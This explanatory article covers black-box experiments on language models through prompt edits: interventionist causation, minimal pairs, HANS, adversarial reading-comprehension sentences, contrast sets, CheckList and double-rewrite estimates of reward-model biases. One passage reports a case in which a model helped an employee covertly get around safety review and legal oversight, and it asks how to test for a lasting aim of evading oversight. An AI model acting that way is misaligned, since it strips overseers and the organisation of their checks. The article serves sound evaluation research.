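# What Experiments on Prompts and Scenarios Can Explain About a Black-Box Model

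## What it means to experiment on a model through its inputs

A large language model takes in text (the prompt) and produces text in reply. Most people who use one, and many who test one for a living, can only send prompts and read replies. Usually only the company that runs the model can see its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each prompt). An outsider can still run experiments by changing one thing in the prompt, sending both versions many times, and counting how often the replies differ in some stated respect.

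Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on Google's Gemma-3-27B in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a larger study of how to test explanations of model behavior. They asked the model to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script, randomNum(max, min), picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than max, then adds min. The name "max" is misleading, because randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the output as if max were its upper limit, which would make the range 2 to 9 in this example. The researchers then renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, and the mistake appeared in one of 30 new responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

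Gemma's weights are public, so the researchers could have looked inside. This experiment didn't need them to.

### What the experimenter can send and see

With black-box access, a tester can send a model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its weights or activations. Outside testers often have only this kind of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, they commonly work through a black-box API (a channel for sending requests by program), which developers provide at their discretion.

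The most limited black-box access is chat alone, where the experimenter types a message and reads the answer. Better access includes output probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, documents a setting that returns the logarithms of these probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. They can reveal a shift in probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, which thirty samples would almost certainly miss. They help less when the behavior is spread over a paragraph, as in the Gemma case, where no single token contains the mistake. Writers disagree about whether log-probabilities count as black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*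 (2026) classifies them as "grey-box" access, alongside hidden activations. Under the definition used here, they count as black-box access because they are outputs.

Some services also let users write the start of the model's response, which developers call prefill. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, where the user starts the model's answer with "The best answer is (". The model continues from there, and the natural next token is a letter. An experimenter could use prefill to make Gemma state a range in every response.

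These extras are getting scarcer, and with the newest models an experimenter may have only prompts, replies and a count. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models (models that write out working before they answer), though the same user still got some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, both prefill and the settings that control randomness can return errors. On Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November, a request fails if someone edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's later reasoning, so an experimenter can't change the first turn while holding that reasoning fixed.

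The count needs many replies because the same prompt can produce different replies. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the researchers had drawn only one response to each version of the script, they would have missed the contrast about one time in six at the rates they measured. Single replies can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist, which is a worse error. If a behavior appears half the time whatever the prompt, single replies to two versions will differ in whether they show it half the time, even though the edit had no effect.

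Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem. A model that always gives its most likely answer would give the same answer whether its probability was 95% or 55%, so the experiment would miss a change from one to the other. A temperature of zero also does not guarantee repeatable output. OpenAI warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed" even for requests with a fixed random seed.

### What counts as an intervention

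Saying that the parameter names caused the mistake requires an account of causation. The account that fits experiments best is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes alongside its rivals. Interventionism starts from the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way would change E.

The qualification "in the right way" matters because two things can occur together without one causing the other. A barometer falls before a storm, but only because low air pressure produces both. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y when one *observes* that X has the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when one *sets* X to x. These probabilities differ for barometers and storms, and they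 could differ for prompts too. Someone searching through chat logs might find more mistakes with scripts that have parameters called max and min, when the real reason is that those scripts are longer.

An intervention on X is a change to X, made from outside, that can affect Y only through X. Woodward, partly in work with Christopher Hitchcock, spells this out in four conditions. In the Gemma case, X is the choice of parameter names, Y is the range given in the response, and the intervention is renaming the parameters.

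1. **The intervention alone sets X.** The experimenter decides whether the names are max and min or a and b, and nothing else has a say. In a single prompt this comes almost free, since the experimenter controls every word. In a long conversation it does not, because the model's own earlier replies shape what comes later.

2. **The intervention does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X.** The standard failure is the placebo: patients recover because someone treated them, whatever was in the pill. Renaming max to a might work by shortening the code, with the suggestion of a range playing no part. "Multiplier" and "offset" are useful here, because they are longer than the original names and suppress the mistake anyway.

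3. **Nothing that affects Y by another route decides when the intervention happens.** An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle will find that needle and storm still move together. Likewise, if someone renames parameters only in scripts that look easy, the easiness will pass for an effect of the names. Comparing each script with its own edited copy avoids this.

4. **Every other cause of Y stays as it was.** The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, and so do the temperature and the model itself. The model is easy to forget when a company hosts it, since the company can alter its systems between two batches of requests. OpenAI's responses carry a "fingerprint" so that users can watch for this.

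For prompt edits, the trouble is mostly with the second and fourth conditions, because it is hard to change a word without also changing the length, the tone or what the passage implies. Access to a model's internals does not remove this problem. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) applied Woodward's account to attention weights, the numbers inside a network that govern how much it draws on each part of its input. The paper concluded that attention layers cannot causally explain what a model does with text, because interventions on them are not surgical enough.

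### What would have happened, and how widely it holds

The result of an intervention is a counterfactual, a statement of what the model would have done if its input had been different in a specified way. According to Woodward, explaining an outcome means being able to answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions, though philosophers dispute whether that is enough.

On the interventionist reading, a statement of the form "if X were x, Y would be y" is true only if *every* intervention that sets X to x, in the circumstances at issue, would be followed by y. The researchers ran the one edit described by "if the names were a and b, the mistake would nearly vanish." But "if the names were neutral, the mistake would nearly vanish" covers every pair of neutral names anyone might choose, and they tested two pairs.

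The range of invariance of a causal generalization is the set of changes under which it continues to hold. Invariance is a central idea of *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997). For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it, until the weight is enough to deform it. The rule is still causal and useful, provided one knows roughly where it stops holding. For the rule "names that suggest a range produce the mistake", the reported tests cover four pairs of names in one script, with one model. The rule may well hold far more widely, but we can't tell from this experiment.

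### Behavior rate and effect

Two quantities do most of the arithmetic in experiments of this kind. Take an input x and draw n responses to it. Let yᵢ be 1 if response number i shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The behavior rate is the share that do:

r(x) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

This share estimates the probability that the model, given x, will show the behavior. Now let x′ be the edited version of x. The effect of the edit on that input is the difference between the two rates:

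effect(x) = r(x′) − r(x)

For the animation script, this is 1/30 − 26/30, a fall of 83 percentage points. In Woodward's framework, the more general form of this quantity is the difference in the expected value of Y under two interventions, relative to background circumstances. Here the background is the unedited part of the prompt, the model and its settings. A different script would change the background, so the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed.

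Averaging the effect over a population of N inputs, each compared with its own edited version, gives:

average effect = [effect(x₁) + effect(x₂) + … + effect(x_N)] / N

Different patterns of model behavior can produce the same average effect, so anyone reporting an average should look at the spread too. If renaming cut the mistake by 80 points in ten scripts out of a hundred and did nothing in the other ninety, the average effect would be a fall of 8 points. The average would be the same if renaming cut the mistake by exactly 8 points in every script.

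Even on a single input, changing part of a prompt may have no effect although that part can influence the output, because another part acts as a backup. Geneticists sometimes see this when they switch off one group of genes and the trait survives because a second, previously inactive group takes over. If the script had also contained a comment saying that the function returns a number between min and max, renaming the parameters might have changed nothing, even though the names alone were enough to produce the mistake. Geneticists address this by disabling the backup before varying the original. An experimenter can do the same here by deleting the comment before renaming the parameters.

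### A question that an experiment can answer

No experiment can answer "Why did Gemma get the range wrong?" as worded. A testable version is whether, in this script, renaming max and min to a and b changes how often Gemma-3-27B describes the output as topping out near max. This version specifies a behavior, two inputs to compare, and a population, which here is a single script. If any of these is vague, the answer can change.

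Karvonen and colleagues measured the behavior by having a second model answer one fixed yes-or-no question about every response. The verdict was "yes" if the response put the top of the range at or near max, and "no" if it gave the correct range or no range at all. So the 29 "no" verdicts after the renaming do not show that Gemma gave 29 correct explanations. If the new names had only led Gemma to mention ranges less often, the rate of "yes" verdicts would also have fallen.

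The choice of comparison matters just as much. The original names have an enormous effect compared with a and b, but a much smaller one compared with "upper" and "lower", which also produce the mistake. Someone who asks only whether the names matter could get either answer, depending on which edit they tried.

Thirty responses to one prompt let us estimate the rate for that script, but not for any other. Broader claims require more scripts, and how we select them determines which population the average describes. The animation script came from a search for surprising behavior that occurred in at least 30% of responses. An average over prompts found that way would probably overstate how much parameter names matter in ordinary code.

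### Three things an edit might show

An edit that changes the output can support claims of very different strength, the weakest being that *this text changed the output*. In the same study, the model was given another prompt for a lighthearted comedy and wrote a story of psychological decline. Replacing "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt with "I love being accepted" led it to write a comedy. This is good evidence that the wording mattered, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the hint of addiction, the slang, or something about the word "hooked" that no reader would guess.

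A stronger claim is that *a feature of the situation drives the behavior*, where many different texts could convey the feature. The randomNum experiment partly supports this claim. Two pairs of names that suggest a range produced the mistake, and two pairs without that suggestion suppressed it, which is hard to explain by a quirk of the letters m-a-x. Four pairs are few, however, and each differently worded edit with a consistent result would strengthen the claim.

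The most ambitious claim is that *the model has a certain goal or belief*, for example that Gemma believed max to be the upper limit. Gemma may have believed this in some sense, but the same counts would appear if it went by the names without ever working through the arithmetic, or if it worked the arithmetic out correctly and then used a stock phrase about numbers "between min and max". Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about behavior that further edits can test, and they exclude claims about the computation inside the model. Further prompts could help distinguish these possibilities. For example, one could ask Gemma what randomNum(10, 2) returns when the random draw is 0.95 (the answer is 11) and see whether it gets the arithmetic right with the misleading names in place.

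The gap matters more when the behavior is more serious than a coding mistake. In one of the study's cases, a model helped an employee covertly get around safety review and legal oversight. Investigators traced this to a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. The line was an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Removing the line tests its effect, and rewording it in several ways would test whether calls for boldness in general have the same effect. Finding out whether the model has any lasting aim of evading oversight would also require looking at situations where no such line appears and where evading oversight would make the model do worse at its task.

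## Writing the edits: minimal pairs, challenge sets and checklists

Renaming max and min was a good edit because it tested a specific suspicion, that Gemma's answer depended on the names rather than the arithmetic. Many suspicions about language models are of this kind, that the model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. Researchers call this habit a shortcut. On most questions a shortcut gives the same answer as doing the task properly, so to detect it the experimenter has to write questions where the two answers differ.

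Between 2017 and 2020, researchers worked out how to write these edits, using models much weaker than today's. Their findings about those models are now of historical interest, but people still write edits in much the same way.

### Guessing from half the question

Much of the early work used natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers built two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by having paid workers write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

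Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It picked the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels. To contradict a premise, they often wrote "nobody" or described somebody sleeping, since sleep rules out nearly any activity. For neutral sentences they tended to add a purpose, perhaps because the sample neutral sentence in their instructions had puppies running "to catch a stick".

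The researchers then split the test questions into those the classifier had guessed correctly and those it hadn't, and gave both groups to three strong models that did see the premises. The best model scored 93.4% on the guessable SNLI questions and 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't control which questions contained clues, and the questions without them may be harder for other reasons. To learn whether a model uses a particular clue, someone has to intervene by adding or removing it.

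### One item, from suspicion to prediction

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for a clue that involves both sentences. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The training data would encourage this, because 2,158 examples fitted the rule and only 261 contradicted it. One item in their test set, HANS, shows how to turn a suspicion into an edit.

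1. Name the shortcut exactly enough that it gives an answer for any input. "If the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, answer entailment" does this. "The model doesn't understand grammar" doesn't, because no particular answer follows from it.

2. Find an input where the shortcut happens to be right. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and the words overlap completely.

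3. Change one feature so that the shortcut and the right answer part. Swapping the nouns gives the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", with the hypothesis left alone. The words and the length are the same as before, but now the money goes the other way, so the right answer is "non-entailment" (HANS merges contradiction and neutral into this one label). The two versions are a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ in one feature and are otherwise the same.

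4. Write down the predictions before running anything. A model that works out who paid whom will change its answer after the swap. A model that goes by word overlap will say "entailment" both times.

5. Add control items, where the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that said "non-entailment" to everything would get every swapped item right, and only the unswapped ones would expose it.

A single pair is weak evidence, so McCoy and colleagues turned such items into templates and filled them with different nouns and verbs. They also covered two narrower versions of the shortcut. One is to accept any unbroken run of words from the premise, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to entail "The actor danced". The other is to accept any complete clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept". For each of the three shortcuts, they wrote five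 templates where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. A challenge set is a collection like this, built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

They also chose a vocabulary in which any combination of noun and verb made sense, because a model could reject "The book read the student" on plausibility alone. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in the constructions used in the templates, so that unfamiliar verbs couldn't explain a failure.

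All four models in the study, including BERT, were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". When it was "non-entailment", they mostly scored below 10%, although random guessing would have scored 50%. Difficulty can't explain that gap, because paid workers did about equally well on entailment and non-entailment items, even though they scored lower on HANS than on MultiNLI (76% against 92%).

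The results also show that the shortcut, as stated, only roughly describes BERT's behavior. BERT scored 0% on simple swaps such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But it scored 39% on items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". A model that followed the overlap rule exactly would have scored 0% on both.

### A hundred copies with the same test score

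McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI to see how much of this result was due to BERT and how much to chance in a single training run. All the copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

The copies were nearly interchangeable on ordinary MultiNLI questions. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93% of the questions on average. But their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS items where the word-overlap shortcut fails, and from 0% to 66% on simple swaps of subject and object.

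On items like the judge and the actor, every copy was right at least 99% of the time where the shortcut works and at most 4% of the time where it doesn't. HANS uses separate batches of sentences here, not matched pairs, but the averages still give a rough idea of the effect. The copies answered "entailment" nearly 100% of the time in the batch where the shortcut works and 99% of the time in the batch where it doesn't. A model that read the sentences correctly would have gone from 100% to zero.

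An ordinary test set can't reveal any of this, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same clues in about the same proportions. A model that learned some grammar can get the same score on it as a model that learned the shortcut. We can use the score to predict how often a model will be right on more questions of that kind, but not to determine which rule it follows or what it will do when the questions change. If a company retrains a hosted model, the new version may match the old one on every published benchmark and still behave differently on the edited inputs, so the experimenter has to run them again.

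Researchers could also examine the weights of these copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one of the later studies to do so, recounts that grouping the copies by their scores on the overlap items gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by their weights after training. Each group lies in its own low-error region. So HANS had detected a real difference inside the models, although the scores alone couldn't show what it was.

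### Edits that keep the right answer, and edits that change it

The swap in HANS changes the right answer, so a good model has to change its answer too. An experimenter can also make an edit that doesn't affect the right answer and check whether the model's answer stays the same. Jia and Liang (2017) did this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a passage from the paragraph. They suspected that models looked for a sentence with the same words as the question and took the answer from it.

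So they added a sentence that resembled the question without answering it. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. The added sentence reads "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model switched its answer to Jeff Dean. A program made such sentences in bulk by replacing names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, supplying a fake answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Paid workers then fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

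Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang tried several sentences on each question and kept whichever lowered the model's score most, so this drop describes a bad case rather than a typical one. When they picked one sentence at random, the scores of the four models they studied most closely fell from 71–80% to 39–47%, while human scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

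The best evidence for the suspicion is where the wrong answers came from. When one of those four models went from right to wrong, it took its new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People who made mistakes took their answers from that sentence only 27.3% of the time. If the extra sentence had only made the paragraph longer and harder, the models' wrong answers should have come from all over the paragraph. The same check is useful whenever a suspected shortcut would lead to one particular wrong answer.

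Edits that preserve the right answer can't detect a model that never changes its answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore recommended small edits that usually change the right answer. A contrast set is a group of such edits to one original test question. In one of their sets, the model sees two photographs and has to say whether two chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", changes the right answer from true to false.

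The team wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, usually taking one to three minutes per edit. They scored models on consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. On the photograph task, one model scored 76.4% on the original questions and 61.1% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 30.1%. On film reviews, where the edits turned praise into criticism or the reverse, the figures were 93.8%, 84.2% and 77.8%. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets (nobody answered their own questions) and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions than on the originals.

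Their most telling example is a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs. For each combination of words like "demanded talks with", it seems to have favored the same reading whatever came next. Such combinations are rare enough that an ordinary test might never have shown the problem.

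Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without looking at any model's answers, because choosing edits that make one model fail tailors the test to that model's quirks. Jia and Liang's worst-case search instead uses a model's answers to choose edits that make it fail. This is a better way to find out how badly a model can go wrong, but a worse way to estimate how often it will.

### A checklist of things to try

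The studies so far each began with one suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a more systematic approach borrowed from software testing. The tester draws up a grid whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, knowing common words, or tracking the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The tester then tries to write at least one test for each cell.

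A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test edits an input in a way that should not change the output. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The examples below show one test of each type and how often Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed it in late 2019.

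| Test type | Example | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | A negative verdict | 54.2% |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | The verdict changes, and its probability moves by more than 0.1 | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | The score becomes more positive by more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

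The directional test belongs in the vocabulary row and checks whether the service mishandles plainly negative words. The tester collects real tweets to airlines, such as one complaining that the airline's service "sucks", and gets a score for each. Then the tester adds a short insult to the end of each tweet and gets a second score. An insult shouldn't make any tweet more positive, so the tester can use thousands of real messages without labeling how positive each one is. The margin of 0.1 keeps tiny score changes from counting as failures.

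Google's service failed on 34.6% of the tweets, Amazon's on 5.0% and Microsoft's on 0.8%. Adding praise instead serves as a control. Phrases such as "You are extraordinary" lowered Google's score by more than 0.1 in 12.4% of tweets, so its failures with insults weren't simply due to any extra sentence raising the score. But adding a random web address or username changed Google's verdict on 13.4% of tweets, so some of those failures may have come from adding text of any kind rather than from the meaning of "lame".

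Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of these services. The team had already tested the service extensively, using its own collections of examples for problems such as negation, but still found many previously unknown bugs.

### Altered problems for newer models

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to mathematics and reasoning problems. Mathematics suits the method because anyone who changes a number can recompute the answer. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) traces this line of work back to SVAMP, a 2021 set of reworked word problems, and to later sets such as GSM-Symbolic, which vary problems from a popular school-mathematics benchmark. Researchers usually suspect that a model has memorized published problems or the recipes for solving them.

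*MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates these with two kinds of edit to competition problems. A simple edit changes the problem but leaves the old method of solution working. A hard edit looks about as small, but the old method no longer works. A model that memorized only the answer should fail both versions, while one that memorized the method should fail only the hard version. The hard versions also require more advanced mathematics, so a lower score on them could mean that the model is reciting a memorized method or that the problems are simply harder. Checking whether the model's working uses the old method would help, much as Jia and Liang checked where the wrong answers came from.

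Other studies keep the mathematics fixed. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 school problems with versions in which only the characters' names or the number formats differ ("$5" becomes "5 dollars"). It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but fails the altered version, based on one answer to each at temperature zero. This count misses problems that the model solves only after the change. If there are as many of these as there are flips, the average effect of the edit is zero, even when flips are common.

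*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts with problems that a model always gets right and applies seven kinds of rewrite, from typing errors to an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem. The correct response to the contradictory version is that no solution exists. The paper calls the model's success "robust" if no kind of rewrite lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and "spurious" if at least one lowers it by 25 or more. Including an unsolvable version is a good idea because it catches models that answer anything resembling a familiar problem. The rule for labeling success is harsh, though, because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall, and the largest of seven drops will sometimes be due to chance.

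Two recent studies test how familiar patterns affect models' everyday reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models real riddles and plain questions written like riddles but containing no trick. The models treated the real riddles as riddles in 82.7% of trials and the plain questions as riddles in 49.7%, so they distinguished the two, but not nearly well enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the plain questions literally, but each of the other eight models treated more than a third of them as riddles. *BrainBench* (2026) instead uses questions in which one detail makes the usual answer wrong. For example, walking is normally the sensible way to get somewhere close, but not if you're going to have your car washed. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type.

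Models have improved quickly since those tests. The most recent results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November. It has 544 short questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families. Each family has an original and three close variants, which might rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

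On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, they averaged 86%. To estimate that second figure from six responses, the researchers calculated the chance that four responses picked at random would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, the chance for one question is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

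where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. They then multiplied the results for the four questions. Suppose a model answers 23 of a family's 24 attempts correctly. Three questions contribute 1, and the fourth contributes C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15. The whole family scores one third because of a single slip. A score of 86% therefore doesn't mean that 14% of the answers were wrong. It means that these models still can't be counted on to get an easy question right every time, in every version.

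Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had trouble with only one of their four variants, and different models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failures. Something about that variant is hard for models, but we can't tell what from the scores, because the variants weren't designed as minimal pairs and can differ in several ways at once. Finding out would require changing one feature of that variant at a time.

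The best models no longer use some old shortcuts. The benchmark's text tasks include reversing strings and following instructions about what to leave out, so a model couldn't do them if it ignored word order, as BERT did with the judge and the actor, or stumbled over "not". GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic families, even under the strict measure. Surface changes also do little harm on average. For the top 12 models, the rate of getting four out of four right differs by at most 4.5 points between the originals and the variants. That doesn't settle whether models recite *published* problems, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new ones.

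Models still sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked, though less often than before. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is less than 1% of all responses, including those from small, cheap models. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects, which looks more like a limit of perception than a shortcut. The questions were easy, but each was included only if at least one earlier model had got it wrong, so failures on everyday questions are probably rarer.

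### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

The method's main weakness is that it tests only the shortcuts somebody has thought of. Failing HANS shows that a model has a problem with word overlap, but passing doesn't show that it reads the sentences properly, because it may be using another shortcut that HANS doesn't cover. Gardner and colleagues say their own contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", and they don't expect even experts to foresee every gap.

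Training a model to avoid one shortcut can teach it another, so a pass after retraining can easily mislead. When Jia and Liang retrained a model on paragraphs with distracting sentences, its score on such paragraphs rose from 35% to 70%. They then moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, and the retrained model scored only 39%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training, and in one run they included passive sentences only where the right answer was "non-entailment". BERT then scored 0% on passives where the answer was "entailment", probably because it had learned to answer "non-entailment" for any passive sentence.

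A list of abilities to consider helps people think of more things to test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 language-technology practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided covered about three abilities each and found an average of 2.2 significant bugs. Those given short descriptions of abilities to consider covered more than seven and found 5.5 bugs. Adding software for generating examples raised the average only slightly, to 6.2. Each group had only six people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the unaided testers mainly lacked ideas about what to test.

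Models can now supply ideas too, which is the best reply to the objection. CheckList already used a language model to fill gaps in templates, with "I really ___ the flight" yielding "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret". *Seirênes* (2026), a study of training models to withstand distraction, used Gemini 3 Flash to write the distracting passages for several of its tests. Current models can also read a batch of odd responses, suggest what might be causing them, and write the edits to test that explanation.

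This makes the search much wider, but not complete. A model that proposes shortcuts may overlook the same ones as the model under test, especially if the two had similar training. Keeping only the edits that cause failures also brings back the bias that Gardner and colleagues tried to avoid, so the experimenter should use fresh inputs to confirm any shortcut the model finds. A model can also write edits faster than anyone can read them, so it's easy to miss edits that change more than intended.

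## Checking that an edit changes only what it was meant to change

The quickest way to produce thousands of edits is to ask a language model to change one attribute of each text and leave the rest alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o that instruction. It also corrected typos it hadn't been asked to fix, and it sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. One text was a question about whether the user wanted folded clothes to be always the same size or perfectly square. After GPT-4o changed the text's sentiment to positive and then back to negative, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

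An off-target change is anything an edit alters besides the feature it should alter. Human writers make them too. A politer version of a request is usually longer, and a more urgent one tends to have shorter sentences.

An edit can also change more than intended even when the text changes exactly as planned. Changing $5 to $8 in a prompt about groceries alters one character, but a reader may infer from the higher price that the shop is expensive or that prices have gone up everywhere. Likewise, adding "I'm a nurse" to a medical question suggests things about the writer's training and reasons for asking. Comparing the two texts word by word won't reveal these inferences.

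Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes several causes at once. *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be fat-handed, and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. Prompt edits have a similar problem. Off-target changes and unintended inferences both violate the second of Woodward's conditions, because they affect the output by a route that bypasses the feature under test.

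### Making the rewriting errors cancel

Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score the quality of a response and which companies use to train language models. Developers want to know what these scores depend on, for example whether longer answers get higher scores just for being longer. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't settle this, because the long answers may also be better. Comparing each answer with a lengthened copy is an improvement, but the copy also contains the rewriter's corrections.

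RATE deals with this by rewriting twice:

1. Take a response y and record whether it has the attribute (W = 1) or lacks it (W = 0).
2. Have a language model rewrite it so that the attribute flips.
3. Have the model rewrite the result so that the attribute flips back.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it. The original plays no part in the subtraction.

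Write R for the score and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value w. The difference for one response is then

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

and the average of δ over all the responses estimates the average effect of the attribute.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table uses one reward model's scores for two of their reviews. The single-rewrite column compares the original with the first rewrite, and the double-rewrite column compares the two rewrites.

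| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, 30% of words misspelled | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

In the first review, GPT-4o removed the opening "It" and also fixed the spelling, and the score rose by two points. Comparing the original with this rewrite alone would attribute the effect of the misspellings to the opening vowel. The second rewrite restored "It" but not the misspellings, so the two rewrites being compared were both spelled correctly. In the second review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. The change from "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend"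 was unintended, but it also appeared in both rewrites.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. Suppose that the score is a sum A(w) + B(e), where w is the attribute and e stands for everything the rewriter might disturb, such as spelling. If e′ is the state of those things after one rewrite and e″ their state after two, the expected difference for a response that has the attribute is

A(1) − A(0) + E[B(e″)] − E[B(e′)]

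The main assumption is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution in both directions, which makes the last two terms cancel. The sum also leaves out interactions, so it assumes that good spelling has the same effect whether or not the attribute is present. Reber and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average under these assumptions, but they offer the proof only to show that the method can work, since real rewriters may not meet both assumptions.

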